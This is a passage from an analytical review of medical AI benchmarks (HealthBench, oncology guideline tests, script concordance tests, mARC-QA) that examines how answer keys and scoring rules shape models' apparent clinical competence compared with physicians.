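| Wrong treatment | 94 | 60.5 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Missed contraindication (a drug unsafe for this patient) | 94 | 56.7 | 38.7 | 74.1 |
| Over-triage (needless urgency) | 72 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 87.8 |
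| Omission of an important step | 94 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 87.9 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78 | 31.3 | 56.0 | 82.7 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67 | 20.3 | 69.7 | 90.4 |
| Wrong dose | 100 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 92.7 |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72 | 19.0 | 66.8 | 88.9 |
| Invented evidence | 50 | 18.8 | 65.6 | 92.0 |
| Overconfidence | 67 | 17.8 | 72.6 | 93.7 |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100 | 15.8 | 71.9 | 90.9 |

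Wrong doses and wrong thresholds stand out because every reviewer who saw one judged that it could change care, yet the HealthBench score fell for fewer than one in five of these errors. The reviewers' judgments come from only 18 reviews of each type of error, but the grading results come from 146 pairs for wrong doses and 228 for wrong thresholds.

The real detection rates are probably lower than the table suggests. An inserted error should hardly ever improve an answer, so most of the rises in score are presumably noise from the grading model. Scores fell in 31% of pairs on HealthBench. If noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, it accounts for about 11 of those 31 percentage points, and the grading model really detected the error in roughly 20% of pairs. The same subtraction leaves about 3% on HealthBench Professional. For wrong doses on the Professional version, scores fell and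 rose equally often, in 3.6% of pairs each.

Most of the problem comes from gaps in the checklists. A physician writes the criteria before seeing the model's answer and cannot list every wrong dose a model might give. The checklists catch under-triage more often because "tell this patient to go to hospital" is an obvious criterion to include. When Farrow and colleagues regraded some HealthBench answers with two other models, the score still most often stayed the same, so a better grader alone would not fix this.

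They also looked up each claim online for 380 pairs in which the checklist had shown no difference. This flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked which of those claims were real mistakes.

The errors in Farrow and colleagues' study were artificial, so the study does not show how often models make such mistakes unprompted. Newer models make fewer errors. In its August update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on prompts chosen to be difficult. An error that the checklist misses would not lower a physician's score either, so missed errors favour models over physicians only if models make more of them. Models may do so when their answers are longer and contain more claims, but nobody has measured this on HealthBench.

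### Do checklists favour long, cautious answers?

Experienced clinicians tend to write briefly. For *WHBench*, a test on women's health, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) collected doctors' and fertility nurses' answers to 47 questions. The answers averaged 94 words, whereas the researchers put typical model answers at 200 to 500.

WHBench's checklist can lower the scores of short answers. It has 23 criteria, and an expert's answer has only about four words for each. The grading model marks a criterion as failed unless the text clearly meets it, and each failure deducts points rather than just earning none. An answer earns 5 points for advising when to seek further care and loses 4 for leaving that out. A follow-up plan and a guideline citation each earn 3 points if included and lose 2 if omitted. The worst and best possible scores are 150 points apart, so an answer without these three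 items scores 19 points, or 12.7 percentage points, lower than the same answer with them, even if everything in it is correct.

Some of those omissions matter to patients. A woman who learns that she has a hormonal disorder needs to know when to come back. But a doctor who would tell her in the clinic may not bother to write it down for a researcher, and the checklist score doesn't show whether the doctor forgot or thought it went without saying.

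OpenAI's adjustment removes some of the advantage longer answers have. Its rate for the original HealthBench is 2.99 points per 500 characters, or about 6 points per 1,000. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same effect, 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, when two models were asked for concise, normal and detailed answers on a different test. The effect is half as large on HealthBench Professional, so length alone would explain the 15-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians only if the model's answers were about 5,200 characters longer. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although a rate estimated from models' answers may not hold for a doctor's three-sentence reply. The correction is also an average, so it is the same for useful text as for padding of equal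 length.

The inserted errors give a hint of how the checklists treat caution, which is harder to measure than length. On HealthBench, the score fell in 73% of pairs when the altered answer wrongly told a patient to wait (under-triage), and in 47% when it raised a needless alarm (over-triage). Training a model to score well on such checklists would therefore favour too much urgency over too little. This resembles defensive practice and is partly reasonable, since sending a patient with a heart attack home is worse than sending someone with indigestion to hospital. The reviewers similarly judged that under-triage could change care in every case, but that over-triage could do so in only 72% of reviews. On the Professional version, the scores hardly changed for either error.

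### Losing marks for an unrequested citation

Unlike OpenAI, Zhao and colleagues made the link to written rules explicit in their November 2026 benchmark. Physicians wrote 1,536 items and connected every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. They also checked that the passage applied to the patient in the case, which was not part of Kaul and Khurshid's search.

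The items come in three levels. Ten models scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. They scored between 29% and 66% on 852 short written cases that contain only the information needed, and between 18% and 45% on 365 full laboratory reports, where the model has to identify the problem itself.

Part of that fall comes from the grading. On the laboratory reports, one group of criteria requires the answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt only asks the model to interpret the case. For example, when a report suggests fatty liver disease, a model can correctly work out the patient's risk of liver scarring and explain what it means, but still lose those points because it names no guideline. The models averaged 16.5% on this group and 36.6% on applying the rule to the patient,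 and all ten did better at applying rules than at citing them.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct conclusion can lose points in this way. They defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician verify the advice. That is a good reason to want citations in a medical product, but a fairer test would ask for them in the prompt. The score partly measures whether a model cites sources without being asked, and an answer that relied on an equivalent international guideline may have received no credit.

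This complicates the argument that written protocols make AI look more competent than it is, because here an answer key built from written rules made models look worse. Citations don't explain all of the low scores, since models also averaged only 16.0% on a separate group of criteria for recommending next steps. The gap between reciting guidelines and using them seems real, although the three levels also differ in format and no physicians took the test for comparison.

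The short cases favour protocol-matching. The writers started from a rule with a defined population, inputs and threshold, and built each case to fit it, so no case falls outside its protocol. A score of 100%, which none of the ten models achieved, would show that a model has the valuable ability to apply rules correctly, but not that it knows when to set one aside.

### What the checklists measure beyond the rules

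OpenAI defends its benchmarks by saying that they test judgment as well as knowledge. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists "recognizing when more context is needed" and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence as part of good judgment. The conversations are realistic, and those in HealthBench Professional come from clinicians' real queries, which are less tidy than exam questions. Physicians also chose the criteria for each conversation individually and could include whatever they thought mattered for that patient.

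Kaul and Khurshid's classification sets aside some criteria that test judgment. Their 150 "not clinical" criteria cover formatting but also context-seeking, which is whether the model asks for missing information. Deciding whether there is enough information is a central part of judgment, and it would be hard to find a guideline passage that supports a criterion about what to ask in a particular chat. Including all 150 criteria in the total lowers the share with guideline support from 89% to 78%. Kaul and Khurshid don't report how many of the 150 concern context-seeking, so the share of the benchmark that tests it is unclear.

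There is also little evidence on how well the checklists detect a failure to ask. Farrow and colleagues could insert that error into only six HealthBench answers, and the score fell for none of them. On HealthBench Professional, it fell for about a fifth of 14 answers. The largest sample was 64 answers on a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, where the score fell for 20% and stayed the same for 70%.

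## Cancer guidelines against real treatment decisions

Cancer guidelines state which facts each treatment decision depends on, so it is easier to test whether a model notices when one is missing. Researchers can also grade the same models against both the written rule and what doctors did for particular patients, which HealthBench does not allow.

### A guideline as a branching tree

The best-known American cancer guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. Each guideline is a decision tree. A doctor starts with the diagnosis, answers a question about the patient at each fork, and follows the matching branch to a treatment or a short list of acceptable ones.

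For colorectal cancer that has spread, the guidelines base treatment partly on whether the tumour's RAS and BRAF genes are mutated. Drugs that block EGFR, a receptor involved in cell growth, generally don't help when a RAS gene is mutated, so the guidelines leave them out in that case. These drugs remain an option for tumours without RAS or BRAF mutations. If the tumour hasn't been tested, the correct next step is to order the test. Other parts of the guidelines leave room for choice. For chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer, the NCCN permits two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, and the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, how well they tolerate one of the drugs, and how long they are willing to be treated.

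For *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists traced the records of 121 real lung cancer patients through the NCCN decision tree, taking about 47 minutes per patient. The records averaged 55,000 characters, and the oncologists followed 82 different paths to 48 different treatments. The best models tested, GPT-5 and o3, matched the oncologist's treatment for 36.4% of patients.

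The oncologists did not always agree either. Two of them traced the same record through the guideline in 11 cases and reached the same treatment in seven (63.6%). Eleven cases are very few, but the result suggests that even an expert would score well below 100% when graded against another expert.

### One benchmark with two answer keys

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, graded models against both guidelines and real treatment decisions. Their Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark has 1,586 items drawn from NCCN guidelines for 69 types of cancer. An automated process, partly run by an LLM, turned each guideline into decision points with a description of the patient, and the answer key is the next step in the guideline. The other 419 items come from published reports of individual patients with advanced colorectal cancer,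 and the answer key is the treatment the patient's doctors gave.

In May 2026 the researchers tested nine models, eight of them less than six months old. On the guideline items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 37.2% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest, with 15.8%. All nine models failed the same 567 guideline items (35.7%) and 278 case items (66.4%).

The guideline result fits poorly with the inflation argument, which assumes that models do well when the answer key comes from the written rules. That assumption held for Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, on which all ten models scored at least 97.5%. But eight of the nine models tested on these oncology items got less than a third right, even though the answer key came entirely from the rules.

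### Choosing a branch, or knowing when to ask

Scores varied greatly with the kind of decision. The table leaves out three items of a rare sixth type.

| What the guideline item requires | Items | Best model | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among options permitted at the same fork | 920 | 49.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21.7% |
| Name the evidence that would settle which pathway applies | 69 | 44.8% (Minimax M2.7) | 34.8% |
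| Notice that a necessary fact is missing | 348 | 24.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 47.4% |
| Choose the right pathway before starting on it | 110 | 19.1% (GPT-5.5) | 64.5% |
| Send the patient to another part of the guideline | 136 | 14.0% (GPT-5.5) | 77.2% |

An example of the last type is a woman with breast cancer that has spread to her brain. The section on drug treatment no longer covers her main problem, so the doctor has to turn to the section on brain metastases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can reason within a pathway but lack the judgment to pick one. Picking a pathway is part of expert judgment, and the benchmark tests it using only written rules as the answer key. So a guideline-based test can measure more than protocol-matching, as long as the patient's description doesn't give away which rule applies.

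However, some of the gap probably comes from the models' tendency to ask for more information. By the researchers' count, that is the correct response to all the items in the first three rows, or 84% of the guideline items. Only about 16% call for treating the patient or sending them elsewhere. Seven of the nine models chose either of these on just 5% to 9% of items, which was enough to make them miss many of the pathway questions. GPT-5.5 did so on 27% of items and scored best on both types of pathway question. Choosing to act more often was not enough by itself, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so on 33% of items but got only 10.0% and 7.4% of the two types of pathway question right.

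The two bold models also committed to a treatment without the necessary information far more often, on about 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Requesting unnecessary information is also a mistake in a real clinic, because every such request means another test and a delay. The answer key reflects little of that harm because it rewards asking five times out of six.

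Between 3% and 9% of the time, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained the right next step but the final answer did not. Training on more guideline text is unlikely to fix this.

### From third place to ninth

GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked third on the guideline items and ninth on the colorectal cases. Its successor, GLM-5.1, ranked second on the guideline items and first on the cases. Zhang and colleagues take such changes in rank as evidence that mastering consensus guidelines and handling unusual patients are separate abilities.

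A model's rank on cancer guidelines can differ from its rank on real treatment decisions, but how far GLM-5 falls depends on how the cases are scored. It dropped six places to ninth on a lenient score that accepts any drug of the right class. It came sixth on the stricter score, which requires the exact drug, although the paper describes the six-place drop as persisting there. The models in fifth to ninth place on the stricter score were also too close to rank with confidence.

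Across all nine models, the rank correlation between guideline scores and case scores is 0.87 with strict case scoring and 0.57 with lenient scoring. A hospital that picked a model by its guideline score would therefore usually get one of the better models at reproducing what doctors did, but not necessarily the safest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest guideline score, but in 6.0% of the colorectal cases it recommended a drug that the answer key ruled out, more often than any other model.

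### Problems with the scorer and the keys

A fixed program graded every answer, so the results are repeatable, but the program could reject a correct paraphrase that a doctor might recognise. When the correct response was to ask for information, the program used a list of synonyms to compare the facts the model requested with those in the answer key. When the correct response was to act, at least 35% of the words had to overlap with the guideline's next step.

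Two oncologists checked a sample and agreed with 228 of 245 of the program's verdicts (93.1%). They saw the key and the verdict while they judged, and the paper credits two of its own co-authors with clinical adjudication, so the check was not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues say the disagreements were only about whether answers were "partial" or "correct", and they think this leaves the list of unsolved items intact. But for 481 of the 845 unsolved items, all nine models had received a "partial". If even one of those nine answers should have been marked "correct", the item was solvable. Still, answers to the unsolved items averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content, so most were not near misses.

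Other oncologists then audited the answer key for 80 of the unsolved items, without seeing any model's answers. Both reviewers considered it wrong in only two. That is reassuring about the guideline items, but only three of the 80 came from the colorectal cases, which account for a third of all unsolved items. The keys for the case items also did markedly worse in the audit than the others, according to the paper.

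A deeper problem with the case key is that doctors publish a case because something about it was unusual, so a patient who received standard treatment and responded as expected rarely appears in a journal. A model that recommends the standard treatment for a published patient will often be marked wrong, even if most oncologists would have recommended it too. Unell and colleagues decided against using the treatment given as their key because it can depend on the patient's wishes, the drugs available, the hospital's protocols and the doctor's experience. A case report may mention none of these.

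The drug matching is also strict. The program calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's drugs that the patient received with the share of the patient's drugs that the model named. If the doctors gave two drugs and the model names only one, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67, which is right at the pass mark. The model must also match the aim of the treatment and avoid any drug the key rules out.

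No doctors took the test. A second oncologist who read the same 419 reports without being told the treatment would presumably disagree with the published choice quite often. Until someone measures how often, the 66.4% of cases that no model solved do not show that the models have poor judgment. The low scores on the guideline items are better evidence of a weakness, because the guidelines determine the correct answers, which the audit mostly confirmed.

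### What newer tests count as correct

Two later cancer benchmarks show how much scores depend on the answer key. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) compares a model's conclusion with that of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who discuss a patient. The grading instructions treat the board's conclusion as the only reference. Any decision the board did not make, or uncertainty it did not have, counts as an alteration, so a model would lose marks for suggesting a sensible extra test.

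*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) used checklists written for each patient and reported far higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 37.2% of Zhang and colleagues' guideline items, scored between 70 and 90 across five categories and two groups of patients. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 77 and 98, but the older GPT-5.1 beat it in seven of the ten comparisons. These results do not yet clearly show that newer models are better at this work, but neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

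### Recognising a recommendation and following it

Poor guideline scores could mean that models don't know the guidelines. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know guidelines separately from whether they apply them. Their benchmark, CPGBench, has 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines in all fields of medicine. For each recommendation, an LLM wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it correctly. In one task, the tested model reads the conversation and has to identify the recommendation. In the other, the model sees the conversation without the doctor's correct reply and has to write its own.

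Eight models from 2024 and 2025 recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2% of them. GPT-5 and the small Llama 3 8B each recognised about 79%, yet GPT-5 followed 63.2% and Llama 21.8%, so knowledge of the recommendations evidently does not explain the difference between them.

The two tasks differ in difficulty, because recognising a recommendation that is already in the text is easier than producing it unprompted. Fifty-six clinicians checked samples of the material and found nearly all the conversations suitable. But the answer key for each conversation has only one recommendation, and the guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. A reply that followed a different country's equally respectable guideline could have counted as a failure.

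Models make mistakes even when they are given the guideline. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM convert guidelines into decision trees and write a case for each path, so that every case has one correct conclusion. They gave 16 models both the case and the guideline text. The best, Qwen3-235B, reached the correct conclusion 75.8% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 75.4%.

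When the models had to get the facts by asking a simulated patient one question at a time, Claude fell to 45.4%, the best result, and Qwen3-235B fell to 26.6%. Some models scored lower because they often failed to complete the conversation in the required format. Claude completed 99.2% of its conversations, so most of its 30-point loss must have come from asking the wrong questions or drawing the wrong conclusion from the answers.

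The models knew most of the rules, but they lost marks when they had to collect the facts a rule depends on or apply a rule without being told it was relevant. Many real protocol cases require both. These results weaken the view that AI follows rules flawlessly and fails only in cases the rules don't cover.

### Letting a program follow the rules

An ordinary computer program can follow rules that are already written down, and programmers have written clinical guidelines into such programs since at least the 1990s. The obstacle was always that the programs couldn't read free text, which patient records largely consist of. LLMs can read it.

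*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MedDEx that divides the work accordingly. An LLM first reads the record and fills in a fixed set of facts. A program then calculates the cancer's stage and follows the guideline's branches, and the LLM writes a treatment plan from the part of the guideline the program selected. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the program's rules, which the researchers reviewed before the tests.

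The researchers tested MedDEx partly on LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer cases in which the answer key is the treating clinician's plan. In one experiment, the program and a small LLM received identical facts about each patient, including the correct stage, and had to choose among nine guideline scenarios. The program agreed with the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The LLM agreed in 38.3% when given only a list of the scenarios, and in 59.5% when also given the guideline's rules for choosing between them. Asking it to reason step by step did not help (58.3%), and worked examples lowered the score to 35.4%.

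The program's performance depended on the quality of the facts it received. Agreement fell from 79.9% to 67.0% when it relied on facts the LLM had extracted from the records, and to 24.7% when the LLM instead supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the stage.

Lu and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow rules better unaided. *LungCURE* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rules help larger models too. It describes a similar system in which rules choose the scenario. With Qwen3.5-397B, a model roughly fifty times larger, it reports that the precision of treatment recommendations rose by 24%, and by 30% when the system also had to work out the cancer stage.

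MedDEx is a reason to give less weight to a high protocol score. Once the facts are in order, following the protocol is the part of the job that needs the least intelligence, and a simple program does it more reliably than a small LLM. Reading the record correctly is harder and more valuable, but a test that supplies a tidy patient description barely measures that skill.

The program disagreed with the clinician in a fifth of cases even when it had the correct stage. Some of these disagreements may come from programming errors, or from mistakes by the software that sorted the clinicians' plans into scenarios. In others, the doctor may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline, as experts in rule-bound jobs sometimes do. The program can't do this, and the score doesn't distinguish justified departures from software errors.

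### Cases that guidelines leave open

Telling these apart requires defining a case that the guideline does not settle. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives five criteria for such cases and applies them to 100 difficult cases chosen for the study. Of these, 78 met at least two criteria.

| Criterion | Cases |
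|---|---|
| The guideline is unclear, or the patient matches none of its standard scenarios | 74 |
| Several factors together prevent direct use of a standard pathway | 63 |
| Another illness or constraint creates a conflict between otherwise reasonable options | 47 |
| The order or combination of treatments could substantially change later options or outcomes | 45 |
| The records show different recommendations or a disagreement between senior experts | 1 |

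One of their patients, a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needed constant oxygen, had a suspected recurrence of lung cancer after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could also permanently worsen the patient's breathing. Separate guidelines for recurrent lung cancer and lung scarring could both be clear and still not settle whether to give radiotherapy.

The first two criteria come closest to identifying off-protocol cases. The fourth is looser, since the order of treatments can matter a great deal even when the guideline prescribes it. Applying the criteria to Zhang and colleagues' 419 colorectal cases would separate patients the guideline did not cover from those whose doctors simply tried something new. Only the first group can be used to test how models perform without a rule.

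Wang and colleagues also found a way to grade such cases that allows for more than one right answer. Twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote six requirements for each of 40 cases, on matters such as which treatments to consider, what to find out first and when to change course. Of the 240 requirements, 101 were acceptable only under stated conditions. A plan scores from 0 to 100 depending on how fully it meets the requirements that apply.

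On these cases, 250 physicians working without help averaged 53.4. Three general models answered the same cases, and three AI judges graded the answers separately. GPT-5.4 scored between 69 and 74 depending on the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 between 57 and 67, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 53 and 55. If the models only matched protocols, they should have done worse than the physicians here, but they did at least as well. This counts against the inflation argument's prediction that AI's lead shrinks on cases outside the protocols, although the study had no ordinary cases for comparing the size of the lead.

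The score is a questionable measure of judgment, however. As with HealthBench's checklists, plans that spell out more tend to score higher. When the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 plans, the score fell for 20, rose for 15 and stayed the same for one. The score did have a rank correlation of 0.67 with two surgeons' opinions of whether whole plans were acceptable.

The study's main purpose was to evaluate a commercial tool, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, and several authors work for the company that makes it. The tool's full reports scored between 95 and 98, but physicians who used it averaged 66.3. The researchers did not record which suggestions the physicians read or rejected, so it is unclear whether the physicians overlooked good advice or had reasons not to take it.

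## Script concordance tests: revising a judgment when new information arrives

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess judgment in cases that guidelines leave open. Each question presents a short case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new fact. The candidate marks on a five-point scale how far that fact strengthens or weakens the case for the proposal. According to *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, the uncertainty in these cases can come from missing information or from the lack of an evidence-based recommendation. Many of the questions therefore can't be answered by following a protocol. If protocols make AI look more competent than it is, AI should do worse on these questions and lose its lead over doctors.

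### How a panel sets the marks

In an invented example, a woman becomes breathless a week after a knee operation, and the proposed diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung. The candidate then learns that her calf is sore and chooses a number from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

The question has no single correct answer. A panel of experts answers it first, and the credit for each answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 because calves are often sore after knee surgery, and one chooses +2.

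| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who answered like a randomly chosen member of this panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77. So even a typical expert scores well below 100%, and a score of 70% doesn't mean the candidate was wrong 30% of the time.

### Ten models against students and doctors

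In a 2025 NEJM AI study, McCoy and colleagues gave LLMs 750 of these questions. They came from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models were unlikely to have seen most of the questions in training. The human results came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors who supervise residents.

An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models, and GPT-4o scored highest with 63.6%. The published version tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

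This result supports the inflation argument more directly than the cancer studies do. On MedQA, o1-preview easily beat the expert level, but it trailed experienced doctors on questions that no rule settles.

A few points can separate students from practising doctors on this kind of test. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 on one exam and 105 students averaged 64.9. Those scores can't be compared with o3's because the questions and the panel were different.

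The newest models in McCoy and colleagues' study date from the first half of 2025, and researchers do not appear to have published script concordance scores for any 2026 model. The closest recent evidence is *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tested 16 models on questions about patient records. The questions seem, from its column labels, to have four types of correct answer. The models averaged 74 out of 100 when the answer was "yes", 67 when it was "no", 56 when the record lacked the information and 51 when the record was ambiguous. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, dropped much less, from 76 on the "yes" questions to 67 when the record lacked the information or was ambiguous. Models of 2026 therefore still seem to do worse under uncertainty, though the gap is smaller for the strongest. The benchmark compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether doctors' scores would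 drop as far.

### Strong answers on a scale that punishes them

McCoy and colleagues traced much of the models' weakness to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and often shifted their estimate when the new fact should not have changed it. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to this. PcMED Project suggests that such training may make models less flexible, but o3, which is also a reasoning model, scored highest. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* adds that some tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident.

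Overconfidence is a serious fault in a doctor, who may stop looking for other causes once one seems certain. But the scoring rule can penalize it too heavily. In the knee example, 0 and +2 are each one step from the most popular answer. A candidate who chose 0 gave the sore calf no weight and scores 0.5, while a candidate who chose +2 saw that it mattered but overstated it and scores 0.17.

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed human candidates' scores and found that candidates could have raised them drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who marked 0 on every question, and so never revised a judgment, would have outscored most of the candidates who used the scale as intended. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that this scoring method "cannot be recommended".

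The models' low scores could therefore mean that they misjudge evidence, or only that they choose "much more likely" more freely than doctors do. Rescoring the answers with every +2 counted as +1 and every −2 as −1, for both models and doctors, would help separate these explanations. If the gap closed, most of it came from how the models used the scale. It is harder to explain in this way why the models often changed their judgment when most experts saw no reason to, because that is a disagreement about whether a fact matters, not just how much.

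### Does agreeing with a panel show good judgment?

Panel scoring also rewards conformity. In *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing the questions, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) acknowledge that the link between agreeing with experts and making the best use of information is inferred. The answer key can also reflect the panel's defensive habits. The lone expert who chose +2 in the knee example scores 0.17 even if the patient turns out to have a clot, because the key is based on the panel's opinions, not the patient's outcome.

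Script concordance tests can also draw on written rules. For *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a geriatrician and a pharmacist drafted cases from real situations and current guidelines on pain relief, and 13 other geriatricians set the answer key. Some of their answers may well repeat what the guidelines recommend.

On the other hand, panel scoring preserves disagreement that is lost in most other answer keys. A multiple-choice exam would give the three experts who chose 0 no credit. In the study that compared general practitioners with students, fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and third-year students 64.0, which is some evidence that the scores reflect skill. However, students may improve because they learn to weigh evidence, or because they learn to answer as their teachers do. *Script concordance testing*, a 2011 review of the evidence, started from the position that the validity of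 conclusions drawn from these scores "has not been rigorously established".

The objection applies to doctors as well as models, so it doesn't automatically favour either. But doctors train alongside people like those on the panel and may share their conventions for using the scale. A model that disagrees with the panel gets the same score whether it is wrong or is right for reasons the panel missed. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* uses LLMs as the panel for teaching. Doing this in a test of AI would make the problem worse, because a model could score well by sharing other models' mistakes.

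### Twenty-one models and a list that had to be perfect

Another way to test how a model handles incomplete information is to reveal a case in stages. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, did this with 29 cases from the MSD Manual. Each case moved from possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment, with some other reasoning questions in between. The models worked through every case three times, and the manual supplied the answer key.

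On the lists of possible diagnoses, the failure rate often exceeded 80%. The manual's questions ask the reader to select all the options that apply, and a model failed if it left out even one correct diagnosis or added one that the manual did not accept.

The same paper's statistical analysis uses a much milder measure, average accuracy, which was about 21 percentage points lower on the lists than on final diagnoses. The models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right, so their average accuracy on the lists was roughly 70% to 80%. Given the failure rate, this is possible only if average accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. For example, suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), so it fails 83% of the questions.

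Leaving a heart attack off the list can harm a patient, but that omission counts the same in the failure rate as a disagreement with the manual over an unlikely cause. Taking the answer key from a written source probably made the models look less competent here than they were.

Mass General Brigham announced that chatbots still underperform at listing possible diagnoses "when information is lacking". In the study, the list always came first, when the model had the least information, so the results can't separate the effect of missing information from the difficulty of the task. By contrast, in a study of emergency patients published in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 had its greatest lead over physicians where the least information was available, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

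Rao and colleagues interpret the lists as evidence that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. However, no clinicians took the test, and the researchers caution that the study was not designed to compare models with humans. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the results reflect the models' basic performance rather than their best.

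The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, also needs to be interpreted carefully. Rao and colleagues plotted a model's accuracy on the five types of question along five spokes, joined the points into a pentagon, and divided its area by the area of a perfect model's pentagon. If the accuracies in order around the pentagon are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, the score is (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5.

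A model that is equally accurate on every type therefore scores the square of its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.81, and 0.81 becomes 0.66, so a gap of nine points grows to 15. Rao and colleagues recommend PrIME-LLM partly because it separates the models more widely, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while plain accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring alone would produce nearly all of the extra spread, and the models ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.98.

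They also intended the score to reward balanced ability, but it doesn't always do so. A model with 50% on two neighbouring types of question and 100% on the other three would score 0.65, slightly more than a model with 80% on all five (0.64). If the two weak types were not neighbours, the score would fall to 0.60, although the model's abilities would be just as balanced.

### Questions where the usual answer is wrong

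*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests judgment with 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA. In these questions, a familiar clue suggests a routine response, but another fact makes that response a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to persist with a familiar method the Einstellung effect. The test doesn't rely on a manual or a panel's spread of opinion.

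In one question, a patient who was born without a brain is taking blood-thinning drugs and is less alert than usual. The routine response is a head scan for bleeding in the brain, but the right choice here is to gather more information. In another question, a blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring the pressure again on the forehead with a cuff that does not exist. Just over half the questions include an option to seek more information. Two of three physicians had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer each question.

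Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models of late 2024 scored between 48% and 52%. The models often gave the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question with trivial changes to the patient's age. These results closely fit the argument that following protocols makes AI look more competent than it is, because following the usual rule loses marks on these questions.

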